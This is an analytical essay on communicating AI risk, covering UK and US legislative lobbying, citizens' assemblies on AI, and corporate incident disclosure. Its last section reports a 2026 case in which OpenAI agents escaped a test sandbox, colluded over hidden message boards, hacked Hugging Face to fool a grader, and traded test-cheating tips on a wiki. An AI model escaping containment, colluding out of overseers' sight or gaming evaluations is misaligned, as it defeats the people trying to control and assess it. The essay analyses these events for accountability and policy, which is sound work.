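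The members who accepted a meeting also selected themselves, as the volunteers at *GM Nation?* did. Neither of García Martínez's accounts gives the number who ignored the emails, and those who replied were probably more curious or more worried about AI than their colleagues. A signature also doesn't prove that a member understood the argument. García Martínez reports that after the first 40 or 50 supporters the rest came more easily, because members saw that colleagues they trusted had signed. Relying on trusted colleagues is sensible for a busy person, but it makes the later signatures weaker evidence that the argument itself was persuasive.

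Members' own words are better evidence. García Martínez wants members to be able to explain their support to a constituent, and at least one clearly can. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, argues that an arms race would endanger the countries leading it, because they could lose control of their own military systems. He also addresses the objection that international agreements are hard to reach at present.

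ControlAI could measure its effect fairly cheaply. It can't approach every MP at once, so it could choose at random whom to invite first, then compare what invited and not-yet-invited MPs said in Parliament over the following six months. Keeping MPs who declined in the invited group would avoid self-selection. MPs not yet invited might hear the arguments from colleagues, which would make the effect look smaller than it was.

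### What Parliament has done since

Parliament now often discusses superintelligence but has not passed a law on it. The House of Lords debated the subject twice in January 2026. In March a cross-party group of MPs led by Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, proposed an amendment to a cyber security bill. The amendment would have let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. In September the government rejected a similar "kill switch". It argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

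On 8 September, Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that ControlAI drafted it. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, but the government called it the wrong approach (Stan (2026), *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Bills from individual members rarely become law without government support, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* predicted that this one would make little progress after its second reading, due on 13 November.

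Questions to ministers have not produced much either. Lord Goldsmith asked what the government was discussing with other countries about the dangers of superintelligent AI. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes existing regulators and an international network for testing AI, but does not use the word "superintelligence".

By late November the government's tone had changed. Ben Lake, a Welsh MP, was due to open the first debate in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI on 19 November (Davies, 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*). Eleven days later Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that AI was near a tipping point, and promised to seek an international agreement on human control during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies. In the same week the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he was "incredibly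 worried" when an interviewer asked about extinction (Lynch, *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction*).

Prime Minister Burnham read MPs part of a letter from the government's AI Security Institute. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*, the institute believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could outrun people's ability to control it. Burnham passed on the advisers' whole sentence, including the caveat, which ministers failed to do over BSE. Others then conveyed less doubt when they repeated the message. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) describes the institute as "not certain", and the government's summary, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, omits the caveat.

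#### How much of this is due to ControlAI

Events in the summer of 2026 are the obvious rival explanation. Narayan (2026) told the Commons in a written statement on 7 September, *Artificial intelligence update*, that AI agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute had taken serious actions their operators did not intend. Burnham credited Narayan with improving everyone's understanding of AI, and relied on the institute's letter. Even ControlAI's founder, Miotti, gives much of the credit to Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti says that lawmakers around the world woke up to the risk after Coxon resigned with a warning that the people building superintelligence thought it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

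The incidents can't explain everything, because the Lords debates and Sobel's amendment came months before them. Most likely, ControlAI put the subject on Parliament's agenda and had a bill ready when events made other members pay attention. It was much less successful at persuading ministers to accept its remedy. In October the government promised to legislate "wherever necessary", which the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, criticised for offering no new power and no timetable (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). The same month, the government did table a clause that falls short of a ban but would give it the substantial power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*).

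### Organisations that leave out their main worry

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, gave a gloomier account in 2026 after two years of briefing officials in Europe and at international bodies. That spring Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company limited it to selected customers. Segerie hoped the announcement would make officials think about loss of control. In meetings with ministers' advisers, it helped make cyberattacks seem real, but the conversation usually stopped there, and some officials asked whether the whole thing was hype. Segerie answered that Anthropic is very good at marketing, but the underlying trend is real.

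Segerie expects almost nothing from a single half-hour meeting. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla found that even ten-minute doorstep conversations designed to change people's minds shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. ControlAI's signature rate doesn't necessarily contradict this, because a member who was already uneasy about AI can sign after 45 minutes without having changed their mind. Segerie thinks officials need to hear the same warning several times from independent people, which is also how ControlAI's support spread from member to member.

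The bigger complaint is that many organisations censor themselves in front of officials. Segerie describes a joint submission to an international consultation by about ten groups, most of which had signed a public call for limits on dangerous AI. The text named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks. Its drafters hoped to start a dialogue and feared that officials who disagreed about one risk would dismiss the whole letter. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks, then declined to sign and sent its own submission. Segerie admits that CeSIA had also censored itself, by removing its website's page about risks to look more like an established institution.

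Segerie accepts that a first meeting need not begin with extinction if the official can adopt a useful measure without believing in that risk. This causes trouble later, when the measure becomes inconvenient and nobody in the department remembers why it was adopted. Covello's honesty rule leaves less room for this approach, because an official who learns that a group left out its real fear has good reason to wonder what else it left out.

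Segerie's team also searched the 1,534 submissions to the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI governance for terms about catastrophic risk. Fewer than 1 per cent mentioned existential risk. The search looked for exact phrases, so it would have missed submissions that expressed the same fear in other words. A reader then found that about 7 per cent, or a little over 100 submissions, raised something like loss of control. Segerie read those flagged for AI that pursues its own goals and found only about ten that described extinction or a permanent loss of human power.

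The low count, which Segerie takes as evidence of self-censorship, fits other explanations at least as well. Many of the organisations that write to the UN about AI may care more about jobs, discrimination or access to technology. To detect self-censorship, someone would have to ask the same organisations in private what worries them most and compare the answers with their submissions. Whatever the cause, an official who read all 1,534 documents would find only a few mentions of the danger that worried the signatories of the 2023 statement.

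### Two discussions in Congress

On 18 September 2025 about 80 people met in the US Capitol to discuss artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) describes the forum. The federation organised it with the Future of Life Institute, which also helped pay for it. Two members of Congress, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, took part alongside researchers and officials.

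The speakers couldn't agree on what artificial general intelligence is. One described it as millions of programmers limited only by computing power, and another as a "deception machine" that would leave governments unable to tell what was true. Forecasts of its arrival ranged from this decade to 20 years away, and some experts thought the idea too vague or distant to deserve attention. The participants broadly agreed that uncertainty was a reason to plan early. They favoured "no-regrets" actions, which would be worth taking whichever forecast proved right. The federation's list of options includes government testing of AI models, incident reports from companies, and contingency plans for a loss of control.

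This is a good way to present uncertainty to legislators, because it gives them something to do without implying that the experts agree. The forum took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The rule makes it easier for a politician to ask a basic question, but it also means outsiders can't learn whether Foster, Lieu or anyone else changed their mind.

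The House roundtable of 16 April 2026 revealed more about what legislators want to know. Members of an Oversight subcommittee met company executives and academics, and *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes their questions. James Walkinshaw worried about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, and William Timmons about fake pornography. John McGuire feared that a military AI might refuse on moral grounds to let soldiers kill. Yassamin Ansari raised the war with Iran and the energy that AI uses. Eric Burlison asked how congressional districts could attract AI companies.

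Eli Crane, a Republican and former Navy SEAL, then asked whether anyone on the panel believed that the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us." He added that the government should seriously fund research on AI safety, because people need to know much more about how the models work. Atkinson was frank about his own opinion, but his answer would have been more useful if he had told Crane that experts disagree enormously about this danger and explained why.

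Ansari's priorities had changed by September, when she helped introduce a House bill to ban superintelligence. By then, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and the incident had also drawn other members' attention. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about it, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. ControlAI had also briefed more than 100 congressional members and staff since mid-2025, but by lgonza's count only 18 were members.

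### The risk of a bad law

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, takes superintelligence fairly seriously but thinks that alarming legislators can do harm, because a rush to act locks in bad laws. He also considers the US government too incompetent and self-interested to be trusted with sweeping powers, so he wants much stronger evidence of danger than Segerie does before the government intervenes.

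The American bills to ban superintelligence show what he might have in mind. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* explains that the House version would pause work on any system trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its safety rules, so slow funding from Congress could prolong it for years. Individuals who recklessly broke some of the provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. But the head of the department would adjust the computing threshold every year, which guards against one kind of lock-in. The House and Senate versions were both still in committee.

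Sobel's bill defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage national security because it can override or evade human authorities, and it sets no fixed threshold. But nobody can be sure that a system fits this definition until someone has built it. The bill therefore also restricts "precursors", and its effect would depend heavily on what officials counted as one.

The British government has a different objection. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, argues that no single country can eliminate the danger by passing a law, and that if Britain forces foreign companies to submit to tests, it could lose access to their models (Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). Sobel's bill already partly addresses this by requiring the government to seek an international ban.

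Segerie thinks the dispute with Ball depends on how likely an AI takeover is. If the chance is near 50%, a flawed law is worth accepting, and if it is tiny, the flaws matter more. This is partly right, but someone who fears a takeover has just as much reason to want a law that works. The Capitol forum's no-regrets measures would appeal to people on both sides, though a supporter of a ban would point out that none of them stops a company from building superintelligence.

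Ball's worry is strongest when legislators support a measure they don't understand. ControlAI both explained the danger to members and drafted the bill that some of them now support. Campaign groups often do this, but a member with four staff should get a second opinion before voting. Parliament and Congress employ impartial researchers who could set out which experts disagree with the briefing and what the bill would do if those experts were right.

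## Citizens' panels, surveys and votes on AI

Legislators are briefed by companies and campaigners who want something from them, but they seldom hear what most citizens think about AI. A deliberative forum is one way to find out. Organisers select a group of citizens, give them evidence, and let them question experts and discuss the issue before asking for their views. Forums on AI usually recruit at random, whereas most participants in *GM Nation?* were volunteers.

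One early forum, the People's Panel on AI, had only 11 members. Connected by Data, a British campaign group, took these members of the public to events around the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, and they wrote recommendations. Many of the larger forums since then have used deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford University in the 1980s. As *DeliberationBench* (2026) explains, researchers poll a random sample of people and give them balanced briefing materials. The participants discuss the subject in small groups, question experts who disagree with each other, and then take the poll again. The second poll should show what the whole public would think if it had time to look into the subject. A citizens' assembly is usually smaller and longer, and its members write their own proposals.

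### Four days in Lausanne

EPFL, a Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, held a citizens' assembly on AI with 40 people from French-speaking Switzerland over two weekends in November 2025. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers sent a questionnaire about AI to 7,000 randomly selected people, and 734 answered. Of those, 177 were willing to give up four days, and the organisers chose the 40 from among them by a lottery weighted to make the group resemble the population in age, sex, education and politics.

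The lottery corrected some of the distortion. People with a university education made up 44 per cent of those who answered the questionnaire, 49 per cent of those willing to attend and 37.5 per cent of the final group. But organisers can correct only for characteristics they measure. About one in 40 of the people who received a letter offered to come, and nobody knows whether the others cared less about AI, distrusted it more or were busy.

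Unlike survey respondents, the participants chose the questions themselves, within a subject chosen by EPFL. They sorted their concerns into eight groups on the first weekend and narrowed these to five issues on the second. They then wrote 20 proposals and approved the wording. The proposals include a federal office for AI, a label for works made by people, an independent body to audit AI, and a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses.

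Most of the evidence came from the host, EPFL. Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center gave talks on both days of the first weekend. The participants also heard from Olga Baranova of CH++, a group that promotes technological expertise in politics, and from two members of the federal parliament. One of the 20 proposals asks for lasting public funding for AI research and names EPFL as a possible recipient. The participants might have proposed this anyway, since 57 per cent of those who answered the questionnaire trusted universities to develop AI responsibly and only 10 per cent trusted technology companies. They also rated the EPFL team's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. But newcomers to a subject can't easily notice a slant in their main briefing, so an organiser that could benefit from the recommendations should let someone else give it.

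The assembly also gave less attention to loss of control than one might have expected from the questionnaire, in which 63 per cent of respondents were seriously worried that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable and 59 per cent about job losses. Of these two concerns, only jobs became one of the five issues. In their opening message, the participants call for limits on AI's ability to make decisions on its own, but none of the proposals deals with this directly. Perhaps people preferred problems that Switzerland could solve, or perhaps the talks focused on other subjects.

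By the end, participants reported a more favourable view of AI on average than before. No public decision had changed by the time the EPFL AI Center published its report in February 2026. The Center offered the proposals as a basis for further discussion, and no minister had promised to answer them.

### An afternoon in Taiwan

In March 2024, Taiwan's digital ministry commissioned a citizens' forum on how large online platforms should deal with false information, including faked videos of real people. The ministry sent 200,000 text messages to random numbers and received 1,760 usable replies, according to its *"Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity" Citizens' Deliberative Assembly*. On 23 March, 447 people met online for an afternoon in 44 small groups, using software from Stanford that manages the queue of speakers and prompts quiet people to talk.

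The organisers matched the participants to the population by age, sex and region, but not by education, and only 12 per cent had no education beyond high school. About half of the participants were supposed to be people who use a computer or the internet at work, to match Taiwan's workforce, but 93 per cent were. A text message about an online meeting on AI will naturally appeal to people who are comfortable with computers, and they may see regulation of platforms differently from people who aren't.

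The organisers set the questions and drafted a handbook with arguments on each side, and seven outside experts reviewed the handbook. Participants watched two short videos, discussed the proposals and put questions to eight specialists. The table shows how some of the participants' views changed.

| Statement | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms should have the main responsibility for accurate information | 88.5% | 85.3% |
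| The government should have the main responsibility for it | 87.2% | 86.2% |
| The government should heavily fine platforms that misuse AI | 89.9% | 85.5% |
| Platforms should have to disclose their algorithms | 83.1% | 55.6% |
| AI has a positive effect on my daily life | 67.2% | 76.5% |
| AI has a negative effect on my daily life | 16.1% | 34.9% |

The first two answers are hard to reconcile. The forum first discussed whether to rely on the platforms or on the government. After an afternoon's discussion, at least 71 per cent of people still agreed that the platforms should have the main responsibility, and at least 71 per cent still agreed that the government should. The questionnaire let them rate each statement separately, so they didn't have to choose between the two.

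The result on algorithms is much more useful. The minister would have learned from an ordinary survey that five in six people wanted platforms to disclose their algorithms. After people heard the arguments, little more than half did. The change is far too large to be due to people answering the same question twice, though a minister would also want to know which argument persuaded them.

Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, credits the forum with a law against fraudulent advertisements. According to Tang, more than 85 per cent of participants were happy with a set of measures, the rest could live with them, and the Anti-Fraud Act passed in July 2024. In May of that year, the Taipei Times (2024) had reported that platforms would have to label AI-generated content, with fines of up to NT$25 million (about US$770,000). Tang adds, citing official sources, that scams using deepfakes to sell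 investments fell by more than 94 per cent in 2025.

The ministry is more cautious, saying that the forum corresponds to a bill the cabinet had recently proposed and that the duty to label deepfakes is in line with public expectations. Support for heavy fines was already 90 per cent before anybody discussed them, so a survey would have given the government the same encouragement. The fall in scams, if the figures are right, is good evidence for the law but not much evidence about the forum. The forum may still have helped the government answer its opponents. Tang recalls that no party had a majority in the legislature, and a minister has a stronger case after showing that ordinary people have examined a measure and still support it.

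Trust in the ministry also rose, from 59 to 68 per cent. Covello would expect trust to rise among people who feel heard. However, the ministry's contractor asked the question just after a pleasant event, and trust in scholars rose by about as much.

### Forums that AI companies help to run

Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held their first deliberative poll on AI in 2023, about chatbots, and the next in 2024, about AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user. In November 2025 the lab held a wider forum on agents with Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that 503 people in the United States and India took part. Academics and non-profit groups, including the Collective Intelligence Project, checked the briefing materials for balance, and some of them also answered participants' questions.

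Participants were happy for agents to do low-risk tasks but cautious about medical and financial ones, unless an agent had to ask for approval before it acted. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists these preferences but does not mention any product that changed because of them. A company may have changed something without announcing it, but then participants have no way of knowing that their views had any effect.

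In the same month, Meta and the lab asked 319 Americans about glasses with built-in AI. The lab also surveyed a control group that did not take part in the discussions, a safeguard that *GM Nation?* lacked (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). After the discussions, the share of participants who wanted to control when the glasses record rose from 72.5 to 85.5 per cent. Support for having no rules on their use in public fell from 36 to 24 per cent, and support for letting workplaces and schools set their own rules rose from 63 to 80 per cent.

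The share who wanted governments to decide how people use the glasses in public rose from 32 to 39 per cent, but much of the extra support seems to have come from people who previously had no view rather than from people who changed their minds. The share with no opinion fell by 7 points, and the average score on the ten-point scale rose only from 4.05 to 4.25, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

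The choice of questions matters more than the statistics. Participants could say who should decide how people use the glasses, but these proposals did not cover whether Meta should sell them. A company naturally asks the public about decisions it is prepared to change. This can help it design a product, but it is a narrow kind of partnership with the public.

People also tended to like AI more after these events. In all ten national samples that Meta and the lab polled this way between 2023 and 2025, the share who said AI had a positive effect on their lives rose, by between 1 and 12 points. Participants in Lausanne and Taiwan also became more positive, the opposite of what the *GM Nation?* board reported about GM crops. Perhaps people fear AI less once they understand it, but every one of these forums had an organiser with a reason to want AI to succeed. Having a critic of AI write the briefing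 for half of the groups would help show whether this affected the results. In Taiwan, the share of people who saw a negative effect on their daily lives also doubled, so participants there were not simply reassured.

#### California's open invitation

In May 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, invited every resident to join an online discussion of AI called Engaged California. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three themes with the most support: making AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's use of resources, and setting rules for safe use. People who volunteer for such a discussion are unlikely to be typical of the public, as the organisers of *GM Nation?* found. To address this, the state plans a second phase in which a smaller, representative group will meet for live discussions,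 according to Digital Watch's *California expands digital democracy platform for AI policy debate*.

The California Governor's Office (2026) promised that the results would "help inform" everything done under an executive order on AI. The European Commission made a similar promise in November, when about 150 randomly chosen citizens gave it 23 recommendations on democracy, which covered AI among other topics (The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*). Margaret Beckett said much the same about GM crops. Such promises would mean more if officials also had to say which recommendations they rejected and why.

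### What surveys can and can't tell a minister

Surveys cost less than citizens' panels, and a good sample represents people who would never spend a weekend discussing AI. Surveys clearly show how far the public and experts differ. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) used a method that Slovic's group helped develop. They asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts about 71 possible developments, such as AI creating many jobs or coming to regard humans as a threat. Each person rated 15 of these, chosen at random, for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value.

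The experts thought the developments more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. They also gave risk less weight relative to benefit when judging whether a development was good overall. The two groups largely agreed about AI in medical diagnosis and its use by criminals, but disagreed about letting AI decide legal cases or political questions. The overall pattern is more reliable than the result for any one development, since only about 25 experts rated each.

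Slovic's group could compare people's answers with death counts, but nothing similar exists for most of these 71 developments, so the gap doesn't show that the public is mistaken. A computer scientist knows more than most people about what AI can do, but not necessarily more about whether a defendant should accept a machine's verdict. People who dislike AI are also less likely to choose a career in it. The gap may not come from ignorance either. Brauner and colleagues cite one study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT considered AI riskier, and others in which people with more technical knowledge trusted it more.

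A survey is much less useful to someone who has to choose a policy. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) reports that nearly eight in ten Americans consider it urgent for the government to regulate AI, but that few agree on what to do first or whom to trust with it. In EPFL's questionnaire, 31 per cent of people wanted the Swiss government to take the main responsibility for AI, and the next largest group, 27 per cent, did not know who should. A minister can learn from these answers that people want something done, but not what they would give up to get it, or whether they would still want it after hearing the other side. In Taiwan, support for disclosing algorithms weakened greatly after an afternoon's discussion, though a majority still favoured it, while support for fines hardly changed.

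A weakness of discussion is that nobody outside the room has taken part in it. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that a deliberative poll reveals a hypothetical public opinion, because its participants have become better informed than the real public. Taiwan's government could say that 56 per cent of citizens would want platforms to disclose their algorithms if they had thought about it, but it still had to answer to voters, 83 per cent of whom may have wanted disclosure. Small groups, such as those recruited for *GM Nation?*, are also poor at measuring how many people hold a view. A group of 40 is best used to find out people's reasons and which compromises they can accept.

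### The votes on data centres

In November 2026 some Americans decided local ballot measures on data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on. In Tacoma, EPA had asked residents only for their opinion and did not say what it would do with it. In a ballot measure, voters know beforehand how their votes will be used. They also have control, and Sandman counts a lack of control among the causes of outrage. People may also respond more strongly to a hazard near their homes than to one they have to imagine. In the British trial of messages about AI, those about environmental harms did best, and AI's use of resources was among the main concerns in California's online discussion.

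Voting has drawbacks that forums don't. Residents who might have accepted a data centre that paid for its own power lines could only vote for or against the measure on the ballot. Ballots also don't record people's reasons. Someone worried about water and someone worried about extinction may cast the same vote, so campaigners against superintelligence can't count every vote against a data centre as support. And a company that loses a vote in one town can try another, perhaps one that needs the money more.

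The votes also show the limits of local control. Residents could decide about the building because their town governs the land it stands on. But a town has no power over what the computers inside do, wherever the building stands, and their work will affect people in other states and countries.

### Who could be the public's partner

Covello's partnership rule assumes that someone is in charge of the decision and that the people affected live nearby, but neither is true of AI in general. California is home to 33 of the world's top 50 AI companies, a state official says in the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026). Newsom promised every Californian a say, but people in Lagos or Lausanne use the same products without having one.

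The companies themselves could act as partners, since they make the decisions and can change a product the next day. Meta's forums have included people in Nigeria, India and Brazil. But a company can ignore a result it dislikes, and the participants can't vote its managers out. National governments are accountable to voters, but only their own, and most have no leading AI company to regulate.

AI companies write "constitutions", documents that set out the values their models should follow. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (2026), the legal scholar Kevin Frazier proposes that a council of 100 randomly chosen Americans study AI for three months and then select three constitutions from drafts by companies, researchers and the public. A government agency would check how models trained on the drafts behaved, and a company would have to adopt one of the three selected constitutions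 to win federal contracts. The council would have more influence than any of the forums described above, because companies that rejected all three would lose federal contracts. But all its members would be Americans, and their choices would shape models that people use all over the world.

Hélène Landemore (2026), a political theorist at Yale, argues in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* for a citizens' assembly that would represent the whole of humanity, be independent of both AI companies and national governments, and decide how fast the most advanced AI should develop. Independence would protect the assembly from the kind of influence that EPFL had in Lausanne, but it would also leave no one to enforce the assembly's decisions unless governments agreed beforehand to be bound by them. Connected by Data's *A Citizens' Track on AI Governance* has the more modest aim of making citizens'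 deliberation a regular part of international talks such as the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Governments would be more likely to accept this because they would keep the final say, but that also means the citizens might change very little.

#### Should the public decide technical questions?

The best argument for involving the public is that people who bear a risk have a right to a say in how much of it to accept and for whose benefit, because this is not a technical question. Covello and Milton Russell made this argument about pollution. People who bear the risk may also notice things that experts miss, as the gardeners of Tacoma did. Supporters often add, as the Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* does, that decisions made without the public will lack legitimacy and provoke a backlash.

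That last argument can easily turn into a plan for calming people down. Rose, who works on AI at IBM but writes in a personal capacity, expects public involvement to "ease anxiety, and boost adoption". It may well, but Covello warned communicators not to involve the public for that purpose. A forum has worked just as well if people look at the evidence and conclude that they want less AI.

The arguments against are mostly practical. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, thinks assemblies are good at setting out what a society values and at judging afterwards whether officials respected it, but bad at diagnosing a technical failure. An assembly takes weeks, a failing AI system may need attention within hours, and the details could be dangerous to share. This division of labour is sensible, but the two tasks overlap, because people need some idea of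 how large the risk of losing control is before they can say how much of it is acceptable. Most randomly chosen citizens would be new to the dispute over the size of the risk, like the people whose estimates rose most at Soares's Harvard talk, so whoever briefs them could largely decide what they recommend. They would need to hear from both sides and to learn how weak the evidence is.

Xiyue makes a good suggestion, which is to ask an assembly in advance what officials may do in an emergency. Citizens could spend several weekends deciding, for example, what evidence of danger would justify shutting down a data centre and for how long. Ministers could then act within hours and be judged later by rules the public had helped to write. But ministers would first need the power to shut down a data centre, and in September 2026 the British government rejected giving them that power.

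## How AI companies disclose incidents and risks

A minister deciding whether to shut down an AI system would depend heavily on information from the company that built it, because AI companies keep the records of what their models do and outsiders often can't see them. But a frank account of a failure can bring lawsuits and stricter laws. It can also promote the product by showing how powerful it is, which is one reason some officials suspect hype. Under the EPA rules, communicators should be candid even when it is against their interest, and in the summer of 2026 OpenAI had to decide how candid to be.

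### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. AI agents running on those models escaped the closed test environment, exchanged messages through channels OpenAI had not authorised, and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face gave the first public account in *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Five days later OpenAI (2026) identified the agents as its own. On 26 August it published a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

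Outside investigators published their findings the same day in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

| Date in 2026 | Who spoke | What was new | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|
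| 16 July | Hugging Face | AI agents had broken into some of its systems, and it did not know which model they ran on | Its users |
| 21 July | OpenAI | The agents were OpenAI's and had been looking for the answers to a test | Security specialists |
| 28 and 29 July | OpenAI | The unnamed model was a research prototype never meant for release, and agents had also used a few accounts on other services | Security specialists |
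| 29 July | Hugging Face | A detailed technical account of the break-in | Security specialists |
| 5 August | OpenAI | Agents had used secret message boards since May and had also broken into OpenAI's own systems | A security conference |
| 26 August | OpenAI | One of its teams had seen warning signs in late May | Specialists, with a summary for other readers |
| 26 August | METR and Redwood Research | About 1,200 agents had communicated and about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was graded | Specialists |
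| 5 September | OpenAI | It had not disclosed another episode, in which agents wrote to outside websites | The public, after others had revealed it |
| 16 September | OpenAI | A framework for future disclosures, and six more incidents | Researchers, policymakers and the public |
| 16 November | California | A lawsuit alleging that the attack was foreseeable and that OpenAI had misled the public | A court and the public |

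#### Speed

Hugging Face followed Covello's advice on early disclosure closely. The agents moved through its systems over a weekend, and the company told the public the following Thursday. It said it did not yet know whose model was responsible or whether the agents had reached customers' data. It also advised users to replace their access tokens, gave an address for questions, and apologised for the disruption.

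OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July and disclosed this the next day, in a statement it labelled preliminary. It deserves some credit for this prompt disclosure, since Hugging Face had not publicly identified the attacker. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI had described a separate escape by one of its models only a day earlier.

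But a company can disclose an incident early only if it notices it, and OpenAI was slow to understand this one. In late May, about eight weeks before the public heard anything, a team at OpenAI noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. In early July, other staff dealt with what they took to be a security problem and restarted the tests, without realising that the agents had been communicating. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the agents got out again within days. OpenAI later calculated that its current system for monitoring the models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It had already been using such monitoring elsewhere, but not on these tests.

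*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes the other episode, for which ignorance is a weaker excuse. For about two months, OpenAI's agents traded tips on cheating in tests on a nearly abandoned wiki for German programmers, making more than 15,000 edits. The activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, so the researchers who uncovered it inferred that the company had found out. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressed them, which does not fully answer the allegation about executives, and did not say when it had learned of the wiki.

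OpenAI first acknowledged on 5 September, a day after the researchers published their report, that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The company argued that the episode resembled cases it had already described and that the industry had no standard for reporting such episodes. Covello advises sharing more when in doubt, which would make the lack of a standard a reason to publish. Two members of Congress had also written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in to ask whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, says the company refused to answer.

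#### Corrections

Some of OpenAI's corrections were exemplary. In July it called one of the models "pre-release", which suggested that customers would soon be using it. A week later it added a dated update to the top of the original statement, explaining that the model was an internal prototype it had since shut away. The update let readers see what had changed and when.

OpenAI explained the agents' motive less well. On 21 July, one day after making the connection, it wrote that "all evidence" pointed to models fixated on finding the solution to a test, which was a strong claim to make so soon. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of finding one another. The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading worked so that they could fool it, because they wrongly believed a grader would check how they had got their answers.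 OpenAI included this finding in its August summary, but it still called looking up solutions a primary cause and didn't point out that its account had changed since July. The difference matters to anyone worried about loss of control, since hundreds of agents cooperating to deceive an overseer is more troubling than a model looking up an answer.

The July statement said that OpenAI's security team had discovered the activity internally, which was true only in a narrow sense. According to the dates in Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer, and an alert led OpenAI to its own agents only on 19 July. In the account given in California's lawsuit, OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control after Hugging Face told it about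 the attack. A trial may settle which account is right.

OpenAI became more willing to accept blame over time. Its first statement thanked Hugging Face and encouraged security teams to apply for access to OpenAI's models, but did not apologise. By 26 August OpenAI was writing that the incident should never have occurred, though its wording still varied. In the technical report, as quoted by Forlini, it conceded that early signals "could have" led to a quicker response, while in the summary published that day it wrote "should have".

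Much of the detail also came out under pressure. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more detail and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged reporters' questions because the company was still investigating. When Hugging Face published its 23-page account on 29 July, OpenAI added seven bullet points to its statement, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face, a much smaller company, had shown that a useful report was possible within two weeks, although OpenAI had helped with that report and investigating thousands of agents takes time.

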